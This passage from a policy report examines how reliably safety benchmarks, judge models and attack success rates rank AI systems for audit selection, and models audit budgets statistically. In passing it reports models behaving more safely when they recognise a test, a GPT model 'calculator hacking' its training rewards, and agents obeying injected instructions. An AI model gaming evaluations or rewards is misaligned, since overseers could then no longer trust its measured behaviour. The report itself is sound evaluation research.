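The order of the models changed much less. The average τ between the rankings from two sets of instructions was 0.89, so on average the rankings differed on fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12 sets. The differences were mainly among the models in the middle, especially GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 84 percent of Zhang's resamples of the requests, those two models were in opposite orders under at least two sets of instructions.

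Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, but the numbers support this better for the unsafe end, which is the end that matters for choosing audits. MiniMax M2, the safest model overall, tied with GPT-4.1 under one set of instructions, and the two switched order in about half of the resamples. A supplementary test also varied the judge model, which lowered the average τ to 0.74, meaning that about two of the 15 model pairs were ordered differently.

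Much of this instability comes from copyright requests. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and the rate of harmful answers to them moved by 39.6 percentage points between instructions. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. An audit body that cares mainly about weapons or cybercrime could leave copyright out and would probably get a steadier score.

The ratios between the models' scores were far less stable than their order. DeepSeek V3 gave five times as many harmful answers as MiniMax M2 under one set of instructions and 75 times as many under another. Both results put DeepSeek below MiniMax, but a planner who divided these scores by the cost of an audit would reach very different conclusions about how much to spend on auditing DeepSeek.

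Zhang used a single benchmark. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used five and split each into its requests and its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale). They tested 13 open models on every combination of request set and scorer. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

The scorers had very different standards. The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark labelled 97 percent of the answers to that benchmark's requests unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of the rankings because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the requests did,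 but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison only suggestive.

Their rankings, like Zhang's, were stable at the top and bottom but varied in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models deliberately altered to remove refusals were always among the four least safe. In between, a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places depending on the benchmark and scorer, and another finance model and a medical one each ranged over six.

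This creates two difficulties for audits. Nobody needs a benchmark to know that a model with its refusals removed is unsafe. The models that moved most were those adapted for a particular field, which are common among deployed products.

### Half marks for nonsense

Weak models are also hard to score because a judge often can't tell whether their answers are harmful. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models of the kind that can run on a phone or a cheap device. They gave 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one, including gibberish and irrelevant replies.

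Suppose one model refuses 55 percent of harmful requests and complies with the rest. Another refuses 30 percent, complies with 10 percent and replies to 60 percent with nonsense. If nonsense earns half credit, the first model scores 0.55 and the second scores 0.60, so the second looks slightly safer. The second model's score would be 0.30 if nonsense counted as harmful and 0.90 if it counted as safe.

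On HarmBench, the judge called 55 percent of the answers ambiguous. Among the 16 models that Shaik and colleagues scored with two judges, a model's rank varied by 7.4 places on average, depending only on how they counted those answers. With a second judge model, the average was still 4.5 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, only 6 percent of answers were ambiguous and ranks moved by less than one place.

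Ambiguous answers were more common when the request was complicated or the reply was incoherent, so the score partly measures how well a model writes. A model too weak to produce usable instructions for an attack gets half credit for safety. That score may fairly describe the danger the model poses now, but it does not measure the model's safeguards. A planner would do better to keep separate figures for refusals, harmful answers and unusable ones.

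### Agreement within a benchmark and between benchmarks

AI agents act through tools, so they need different tests from chatbots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

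The four rankings appeared unrelated. *W* was 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, so random rankings would usually agree at least as well. None of the six pairs of benchmarks showed a statistically significant correlation after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet within AgentDojo, rankings from four simulated settings (banking, Slack, travel and office work) agreed closely.

The results so far differ a great deal in how much agreement they show, and the main reason is that they changed different things:

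| What changed between the rankings | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the judge's instructions | Zhang | τ = 0.89 on average |
| Wording and judge model | Zhang | τ = 0.74 on average |
| Setting, within AgentDojo | Li and colleagues | τ = 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Benchmark, for the same concrete harm, such as fraud | Khan and Hadfield-Menell | ρ = 0.78 to 0.85 |
| Benchmark, for privacy, political campaigning or hate | Khan and Hadfield-Menell | ρ = 0.29 to 0.39 |
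| Benchmark and kind of harm | Li and colleagues | *W* = 0.10 |

The three statistics aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is fairly clear. A benchmark can be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, because it repeats the same kind of attack and scores it the same way. Another equally reliable benchmark may rank models differently because it tests something else. For example, a model that is good at refusing malicious users can be bad at ignoring malicious emails.

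If so, the systems have no single safety ranking, and an average of the four benchmarks would have no clear meaning. The planner has to decide which harm matters for each system. An email assistant should probably be scored on a test of hidden instructions, and a public chatbot on a test of harmful requests.

Some of the agreement between rankings on the same benchmark comes from the benchmark's method rather than from the models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared rankings for the same harm on different benchmarks with rankings for different harms on the same benchmark. For privacy, the correlation was 0.29 across benchmarks and 0.69 within one, so a model's privacy rank on one benchmark predicted its rank for other harms on that benchmark better than its privacy rank elsewhere. Even for fraud, the clearest success, the correlation across benchmarks was only slightly higher than the correlation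 within one, at 0.84 compared with 0.81.

There is also reason to doubt the most striking result, the near-zero *W*. Of the 11 models with full results, ten scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. More strangely, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have an attack success rate of 100 percent on AgentDojo, although no InjecAgent attack worked on them. Li and colleagues explain that these highly capable agents follow every instruction, including the hidden ones. This is hard to reconcile with the red-teaming competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, where attacks on the previous version of Claude Opus rarely succeeded.

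A simpler explanation would be that the AgentDojo column is reversed and 100 percent means the model resisted every attack. This is only a suspicion, but reversing the column would raise *W* from about 0.19 to about 0.56, which would be statistically significant. Both values are calculated from the published scores with the usual correction for ties. Grok 4.20, which is the worst of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks and the best on AgentDojo, would become the worst on all four. Until somebody checks the original runs, this experiment is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict one another.

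### When attack success rates can be compared

Attack success rates seem the most direct indicator, since they come from people or programs trying to break the system. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

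Their main example of incoherence is a comparison of two ways to attack a Llama 2 model. One method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and the other on 31 percent. But the first method produced 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second produced a single answer. If one answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

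$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

A request that almost never works on a single try can count as a near-certain success if it is repeated many times and only one try has to work. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated harmful requests 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model, using a setting that makes answers more random and no jailbreak. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge.

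Two developers who report attack success rates for their own products may well have allowed different numbers of attempts. A planner who ranks the products by these rates would then be comparing how many attempts the testers allowed. FAR.AI's leaderboard partly avoids this because it measures the attacker's effort in dollars, but its results still depend on which attacks the testers know.

Equal effort isn't enough if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Let α be the true rate at which attacks succeed. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

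$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, where half of all attacks truly succeed on each and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The error rates below fit their example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
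| Harmless answers the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| **Measured success rate** | **46%** | **60%** |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge more readily labels its answers harmful. More testing would make both figures more precise but would not close the gap. Something similar happened with a real model, Claude 2.1. Judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

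Test requests can also be mislabeled as harmful. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the collection's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

Red-teaming is still useful, because one successful attack proves that a fault exists, whatever the success rate, and that may be all a developer needs to know. To rank systems, however, the planner needs every system to be tested with the same requests and the same number of attempts, and needs somebody to have checked the judge's errors on each system separately. Checking a few hundred answers per system by hand would cost little compared with even a first-level audit.

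### Models that recognise a test

A score can also mislead when the model knows it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The institute's earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) was more reassuring, since it found that older models did little better than chance at telling transcripts of its tests from real use.

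A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour, and when it does, the direction varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test of a single task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that mentioned a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. These effects differ between models, so they can change a ranking, whereas a bias that was the same for every model would not.

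### Does any indicator predict harm in use?

The studies above mostly compare one test with another, but a planner choosing audits needs to know whether systems with bad scores go on to do more harm. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that nobody had validated the results against data on incidents in deployment. Thirty-four of the benchmarks run in simplified sandboxes, and only two weight harms by severity.

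The closest thing to a validation study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave once people were using them. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the rate of misbehaviour in those replies. After release, they used the same automated graders to measure the actual rate in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

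They compared this with a more traditional test made of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction seven times, about as often as a coin toss would, while the simulation got 12 right. Difficult prompts are good for finding faults, but this evidence suggests they don't reliably predict whether a fault will become more or less common in use.

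The simulation also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, though it did do better in the categories that changed a lot.

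The strong performance of past rates fits Johnson and colleagues' study of workplace inspections, where a simple count of past injuries did nearly as well as machine learning. An audit body that could get last quarter's misbehaviour rates for every product might not need a more elaborate indicator for most of them. But it usually can't get these rates because, as OpenAI points out, user conversations are private and labs usually can't share them with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from the public WildChat conversations were weaker but still informative, so outsiders could try a reduced form of the method.

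However, the study covers successive models from one developer, and a planner wants to compare products from many. It also counts misbehaviour, but the planner wants to know about harm. Rude replies and leaked passwords may be equally frequent but do very different amounts of damage.

Another approach is to build the test from past incidents. In an account of a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI describes turning failures seen during internal use into new tests, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This shows that the tests helped improve one model, which is encouraging, but showing that they rank different models correctly is harder.

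### What software security learned from outcomes

Software security has made more progress on a similar problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation that publishes both, compared them on about 139,000 known flaws. Attackers exploited 3,852 of these during 30 days in autumn 2023.

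| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws selected | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of selected flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

About 2.8 percent of all the flaws were exploited, compared with 4 percent of those with a high CVSS score and 65 percent of those with a high EPSS value. Picking flaws at random would have worked almost as well as using CVSS. The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, because its base score was meant to describe how bad a flaw would be if exploited, not to predict whether it would be. But many organisations use it to decide what to fix first, and an audit planner who ranked systems by capability alone would make the same mistake of ignoring likelihood.

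EPSS does better because it was trained on records of which flaws attackers had used. There are no comparable records for AI systems, and a model trained on public incident databases might predict news coverage instead of harm.

Even the Social Vulnerability Index, which the vaccine model took as given, belongs to a family of measures whose validity can depend on the outcome being studied. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, compared four such models with what happened to communities after Hurricane Sandy, allowing for how badly each place had flooded. The models were best at explaining how many people applied for housing assistance and poor at explaining property loss, perhaps partly because richer households have more property to lose.

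### Bands instead of places

The evidence is good enough for a rough ranking. If a system scores badly on a relevant benchmark with several judges, and again on a second benchmark for the same harm, it probably belongs near the top of the list. This works better for concrete harms such as fraud than for privacy or hate, where benchmarks for the same harm measure different things. The ranking also assumes that the tests were run on the finished product, with its own filters and tools.

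In the middle of the list, however, rewording an instruction could easily reverse the order of two systems three places apart, so a planner should treat most of these systems as tied. The cost of the audit, the number of users and the developer's record of fixing faults are probably better reasons to choose between them than a small difference in score.

Sorting systems into bands doesn't provide the ratios that the knapsack formula needs. A planner can assign each band a rough value, such as guessing that an audit in the top band averts five times as much harm as one in the middle band, and then check whether the chosen audits change if the factor is two or ten instead. That guess should come from people who know the systems and the potential harms, because benchmark scores of 40 percent and 8 percent aren't evidence that auditing the first system would avert five times as much harm as auditing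 the second.

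## How errors in the scores change who gets audited

A planner has to spend the budget even when the scores are unreliable. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the errors reduce the value of the audits chosen. Suppose every audit costs the same, the budget covers a tenth of the systems on the list, and the values of the audits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

### From a noisy score to a worse selection

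With a perfect score, the planner audits the true top tenth. On a bell curve, that tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The average value within it is the height of the curve at that point divided by the share of systems beyond it:

$$\frac{0.1755}{0.10} = 1.755.$$

The chosen audits are therefore worth 1.755 standard deviations more than the average audit on the list. Audits chosen at random would average 0 on this scale.

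Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true value. The planner again picks the top-scoring tenth, whose scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. But a system that scores *s* standard deviations above the mean has an expected true value 0.5*s* standard deviations above the mean, because part of its high score is luck. The expected true value of the chosen audits therefore averages 0.5 × 1.755, or 0.88, standard deviations above the mean.

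The planner may also want to know how many of the best audits the score finds. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a formula for this. They were interested in finding the people most in need of help, but it works equally well for the top of a list:

$$\text{share found} = \frac{P(\text{score in the top } a \text{ and value in the top } b)}{b}.$$

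Here *a* is the share of systems the budget covers and *b* is the share the planner hopes to find. When both are a tenth and the correlation is 0.5, the probability in the numerator is about 0.032, so the planner audits about 32 percent of the true top tenth.

| Correlation of score with value | Average value of chosen audits | Share of the true top tenth found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 10% |
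| 0.2 | 0.35 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 56% |
| 1 | 1.755 | 100% |

A larger budget can make up for a poor score. If the score has a correlation of 0.5, auditing a fifth of the systems instead of a tenth finds 51 percent of the true top tenth. The planner would need a score with a correlation of about 0.75 to do as well on the original budget. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that, over a wide middle range of accuracy, a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal increase in the share of variation the score explains. But the two may differ greatly in price, and doubling a $10 million audit budget could easily cost more than building a better test.

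### When a few systems cause most of the harm

A bell curve describes harm poorly if a few systems cause far more of it than the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, warns that losses from AI agents could follow this pattern, with rare, severe events making up most of the expected loss.

Suppose the logarithm of an audit's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. An audit at the 99th percentile is then worth about 100 times as much as the median audit. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the audits, so a score with a correlation of 0.5 with log value still finds 32 percent of the true top tenth. But choosing a tenth of the audits with a perfect score would capture 76 percent of the total value on the list, while the noisy score captures 39 percent and a lottery captures 10 percent.

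Choosing systems by the noisy score is therefore nearly four times as good as choosing them by lottery. But a system so dangerous that auditing it would be more valuable than 99.9 percent of audits would still have a 38 percent chance of being left out. That should concern a planner who is mainly worried about one catastrophe, even if the average result is good.

The effect of stricter selection also depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values. If the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps finding better systems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that extremely strict selection does no better than a lottery if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, meaning that huge errors are much more common than huge values. The highest scores then belong to ordinary systems with huge errors.

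*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests that when errors are very heavy-tailed, selecting less than the top 49 percent can do worse than a less strict selection, even if the correlation between scores and true values is 0.9. An audit budget that covers 2 or 3 percent of a list is far stricter than that. But as long as the errors are independent of true value, even the strictest selection does at least as well as a lottery on average.

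Heavy-tailed errors are plausible for audits. The formula for an audit's value multiplies five factors, so their errors multiply too. If a planner estimates each factor at twice its true value, the result is 32 times too high. A typo in the number of users could have the same effect. Somebody should therefore check the inputs behind the top few scores by hand before sending in auditors.

### Why the chosen systems disappoint

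Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimates for the chosen systems will be too high, because choosing the highest estimates favours systems whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

If three audits are worth the same and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 audits, it will be too high by about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate is smaller when the audits differ in true value. With three true values spaced one unit apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the best audit has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their original figures.

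The effect is larger in the top-tenth example. Suppose the score directly estimates an audit's value and is right on average for every system. A correlation of 0.5 then means that scores are twice as spread out as true values. The chosen systems' scores average 3.51 standard deviations of true value above the mean, but their true values average only 0.88 above it. A planner who promised 3.51 would overstate the advantage of the chosen audits fourfold, and the auditors might be blamed for the shortfall.

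The planner may still have chosen well. The problem, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out, is the naive estimate of what the chosen options will deliver. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates that correct for choosing the option that looked best, and an audit body could use these when it reports its expected results.

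Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. When oil companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost. Likewise, when a planner ranks systems by value divided by cost, those at the top often have underestimated costs.

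Suppose 100 audits are each worth 10 units and each really take 10 weeks. The planner's estimates are 5, 10 or 15 weeks with equal probability, so they are right on average. With a budget of 150 weeks, the planner ranks the audits by value per estimated week and selects 30, all of them underestimated at 5 weeks. Those 30 audits will take 300 weeks, so the team will finish only half of them.

### Building one score from several

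Combining indicators into one score adds another source of error. In an invented example, two systems are rated from 0 to 100 on exposure and on the chance of a fault. The legal assistant is rated 80 and 40, and the travel agent 50 and 75.

| Weight on exposure | Legal assistant | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | **62.5** |
| 60% | **64** | 60 |
| 80% | **72** | 55 |

The travel agent ranks first under equal weights, but the legal assistant ranks first if exposure gets 60 percent of the weight. Few people could explain why one weighting is right and the other wrong.

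The last row shows the effect double counting can have. A planner who averages four indicators of exposure (capability, training compute, number of users and access to tools) with one indicator of faults gives exposure 80 percent of the weight, perhaps without noticing.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. A system with 1 million users scores 10 out of 100 if the planner takes its users as a percentage of the largest system's 10 million, but 67 on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 10 million users. An indicator on which all the systems score about the same hardly affects the order, whatever its official weight. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compares official weights with the actual importance of each component in six well-known indices, including the Human Development Index.

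These choices don't always change the rankings much. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) tried 16 alternatives to a plain average on ten fictitious countries. Thirteen of them gave rankings that correlated with the plain average's at 0.88 to 0.99, and most changes in rank were among countries with close scores or unbalanced profiles. But AI systems often have unbalanced profiles, since a developer may guard a powerful model well and a weak one badly.

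A planner can recalculate the ranking under several reasonable methods, as *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) does for countries. Systems selected under every method are safe choices. For the others, *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) describes how to search for the weights that rank a given item as high as possible, which would show whether any defensible weighting gets that system audited.

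Multiplying the five factors of an audit's value avoids the need to choose weights, and the order stays the same whether exposure is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars. But this only works if the factors are real quantities, such as probabilities and amounts of harm, and most indicators aren't.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to pull each estimate towards the average of its group, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. If *y* is the raw estimate, *m* the group average, τ the standard deviation of true values and σ that of the errors, the corrected estimate in the normal model is

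$$\hat v = m + \alpha\,(y - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the group average is 40 and τ is 20. Testers have studied one system thoroughly, so its estimate of 70 has a σ of only 10. Its α is 0.8, and its corrected estimate is 64. Another system has an estimate of 90 from a single quick test, with a σ of 40. Its α is 0.2 and its corrected estimate is 50, so the thoroughly tested system now ranks first.

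Without this correction, badly measured systems tend to be overrepresented at the top of the list. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in other kinds of selection, where a cut-off on raw scores admits too many members of the group with noisier scores, and the members it admits from that group are worse.

This adjustment requires knowing τ and σ, although nobody observes true values. Scoring every system with two independent tests gives a rough estimate of the noise, but it won't reveal a bias that both tests share. The choice of group is also debatable, since a medical chatbot's score could move towards the average for chatbots or the average for medical software.

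Shrinking the scores can also push a system down the list because nobody has tested it properly, which may be a good reason to examine it. A cheap extra test would be better than either trusting its score of 90 or ignoring it.

### How certain is a rank?

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) developed a way to calculate which ranks the data can't rule out in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*. In one example, they ranked five areas of the United States by the income prospects of children from poorer families, and Trenton came third. They then estimated the difference between Trenton and each other area, with intervals wide enough that all four would contain the true differences 95 percent of the time. One area was clearly better than Trenton and one was clearly worse. The intervals for the other two included zero, so Trenton's true rank could be second,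 third or fourth.

The results can be informative or nearly useless, depending on how noisy the scores are. In an international reading test, only seven countries could have been among the top three. But when Mogstad and colleagues ranked the 50 largest areas using noisier estimates, based on families who had moved, any of the 50 could have been among the top five.

The answer also depends on which uncertainty the planner counts. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects. The models had clearly different ranks on those exact questions. When the researchers treated the subjects as a sample of all those they might have chosen, the ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth from the top. Similarly, running thousands more attacks of the same kind would make a safety score look precise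 without showing how the system handles other attacks.

A popular shortcut is to resample the test results many times and record how much each rank moves. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the resulting ranges contained the true rank only 66 percent of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98 percent for ranges based on pairwise comparisons.

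If the confidence set for the top ten contains 40 systems, the planner still has to choose which ten to audit. When everything else is equal, a system with a higher estimate is the better choice.

### The same budget by exact rank and by tiers

Everything else is rarely equal, because audits differ in cost. If the planner sorts the systems into tiers, the bands suggested earlier, costs can decide between systems in the same tier. Suppose the budget is $2.1 million and the list looks like this:

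| System | Estimated value | Cost | Value per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 48 | $600,000 | 8.0 |
| Companion chatbot | 35 | $500,000 | 7.0 |
| Hiring tool | 27 | $500,000 | 5.4 |
| Legal assistant | 26 | $500,000 | 5.2 |
| Tutoring app | 15 | $300,000 | 5.0 |
| Travel agent | 14 | $300,000 | 4.7 |
| Shopping assistant | 18 | $400,000 | 4.5 |

Under exact ranking, the planner funds audits of the first four systems, which uses the whole budget. Suppose instead that the evidence separates the first two systems from the rest but can't separate the other five from one another. The planner then funds the first two and treats the other five as one tier, giving each the tier's average value of 20. The remaining $1 million can buy either the audits of the hiring tool and the legal assistant, worth 40 together, or the three cheaper audits, worth 60, so the planner chooses the cheaper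 three.

If the original estimates were exactly right, this would be a mistake, because the two more expensive audits would be worth 53 and the three cheaper ones 47. The estimates are probably only partly right. Shrinking all five towards their average of 20 makes the more expensive pair worth 40 + 13α and the cheaper three worth 60 − 13α. The two plans are worth the same when α is 0.77, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between estimates and true values within the tier. At a correlation of 0.5, α is 0.25, and the cheaper three are worth about 57 compared with 43 for the other two.

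Shrinking the estimates therefore changes which systems get audited here, even if all the estimates are equally noisy. It keeps the values in the same order but brings them closer together, so differences in cost matter more.

Grouping systems into tiers loses some information. Within a tier, some audits may cost more because the systems are larger and could do more harm, and in that case the tier average is too low for them. Two nearly identical systems can also fall into different tiers.

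### Coverage floors and cheap tests

A coverage floor helps the planner avoid missing systems whose scores are wrongly low. In the top-tenth model, suppose the planner reserves a fifth of the audits for systems outside the top scores and chooses them without using the score. With a perfect score, this lowers the average value of an audit from 1.755 to 1.45. With a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the average from 0.88 to 0.73, which is half as large a loss. The loss shrinks as the scores get worse. It would be smaller still if the planner chose the best-scoring system from each neglected group.

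Cheap screening tests can improve the selection. Suppose a planner wants to find the ten high-value systems in a list of 100. A full audit costs $500,000 and the budget is $5 million, enough for ten audits. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with value, auditing the ten top-scoring systems finds about 3.2 of the high-value ones.

The planner could instead give up one audit and spend the $500,000 on $10,000 tests of the 50 top-scoring systems. Those 50 include about 8.4 of the ten high-value systems. If the test flags 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the others, it flags about 6.7 high-value systems and 4.2 others. Nine full audits of flagged systems would then find about 5.5 high-value systems.

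That gain depends on the test making different mistakes from the original score. If both consist of jailbreak attempts on the bare model, they will probably miss the same faults. Short tests also miss dangers that appear only after long effort. In this example, the score and the test together would leave out about 3.3 of the ten high-value systems before the full audits began.

### The case for using a weak score

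Despite these errors, a poor score is usually better than none. In the normal model, the chosen audits beat the average by 1.755 times the correlation, so any positive correlation helps. A score with a correlation of 0.2 explains only 4 percent of the variation in value, but it raises the share of the true top tenth that the planner finds from 10 to 17 percent. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues showed that improving predictions is especially useful when a planner starts with almost no information.

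The score does better than a lottery on average, but it can do worse in any single year. With ten audits a year and a correlation of 0.2, the lottery would do better in roughly one year in five.

Choosing audits by score beats a lottery only if the systems with the highest scores are worth more to audit than average. A positive correlation between score and value doesn't guarantee this once the bell curve no longer applies. Suppose ten systems have scores from 1 to 10. For the first nine, the value of an audit equals the score. The tenth has a fault so well known that another audit would achieve nothing, so its value is 0. The correlation is still 0.45, but a planner who can afford one audit and picks the highest score gets 0, while a lottery would average 4.5.

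Higher costs can also cancel the advantage of auditing the top-scoring systems. If those audits avert 50 percent more harm than average but cost twice as much, a lottery averts more harm per dollar. And if the scores mainly reflect which base model each product uses, every auditor may end up examining the same fault.

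## How those audited respond, and why some audits should be random

Developers can read an audit body's ranking rule and act on it, whereas a virus doesn't respond to a health department's list of priority counties. Some will repair their systems before the auditors arrive, which averts harm that the five-factor value of an audit doesn't count. Others will find it cheaper to lower their systems' ranking than to repair them.

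### Moving down the list

Suppose an audit body ranks products by benchmark score and number of users. A developer can train its model on requests like those in the benchmark, which improves the score but may do little to improve the model's behaviour on other requests. The developer can also split an app with 10 million users into five apps with 2 million each, so that each app ranks lower although total exposure stays the same. It can also hold back a risky release until the auditors have spent their budget.

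Legal thresholds encourage the same behaviour. The EU's main threshold for systemic risk is based on the computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a very capable model that stays below such a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model, or use more computation when the model answers requests. The European Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. Even without gaming, a threshold divides developers into two groups, while most risks vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out.

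A published cut-off can even make a careful developer less careful. In the theoretical model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a developer of general-purpose AI may do only the legal minimum when that minimum is below the level of safety it would have chosen without rules. That model concerns safety standards, but an audit cut-off might have a similar effect. If audits start at a risk score of 50, a developer that would have lowered its score to 30 may settle for 49.

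Some indicators are informative even though they are easy to fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, propose keeping them and checking some of the claims. In their example, a loan applicant needs a slightly higher score. Earning a credential would cost 0.6, inflating the assets on the form would cost 0.2, and getting caught would cost another 2. If the lender catches 5 percent of false claims, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40 percent, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A 20 percent chance of getting caught would be enough to deter faking. They argue that the best rate of checking is the lowest one that deters faking, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. An audit body could check self-reported user numbers and tool permissions in the same way.

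### A small inspection game

Checking the indicators doesn't make developers do any safety work. Let *S* be what a developer saves by skipping that work, *F* the penalty if auditors catch it, and *p* the probability of an audit. Skipping the work pays unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the saving:

$$pF \ge S, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{S}{F}.$$

If *S* is 1 and *F* is 10, the developer complies once the chance of an audit reaches 10 percent.

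Suppose there are 100 such systems and a budget for ten audits. Under a fixed ranking that everybody knows, the top ten developers expect an audit and comply, though a 10 percent chance of one would have been enough. The other 90 have no chance of an audit, so they skip the work. If the audit body instead draws ten systems by lot, each has a 10 percent chance and all 100 developers comply.

This best case for a lottery requires a large penalty and auditors who always find the skipped work. If they find it with probability *d*, the condition becomes *p* ≥ *S*/(*dF*).

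| Penalty, *F* | Chance of detection, *d* | Audit probability needed | Systems that ten audits can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
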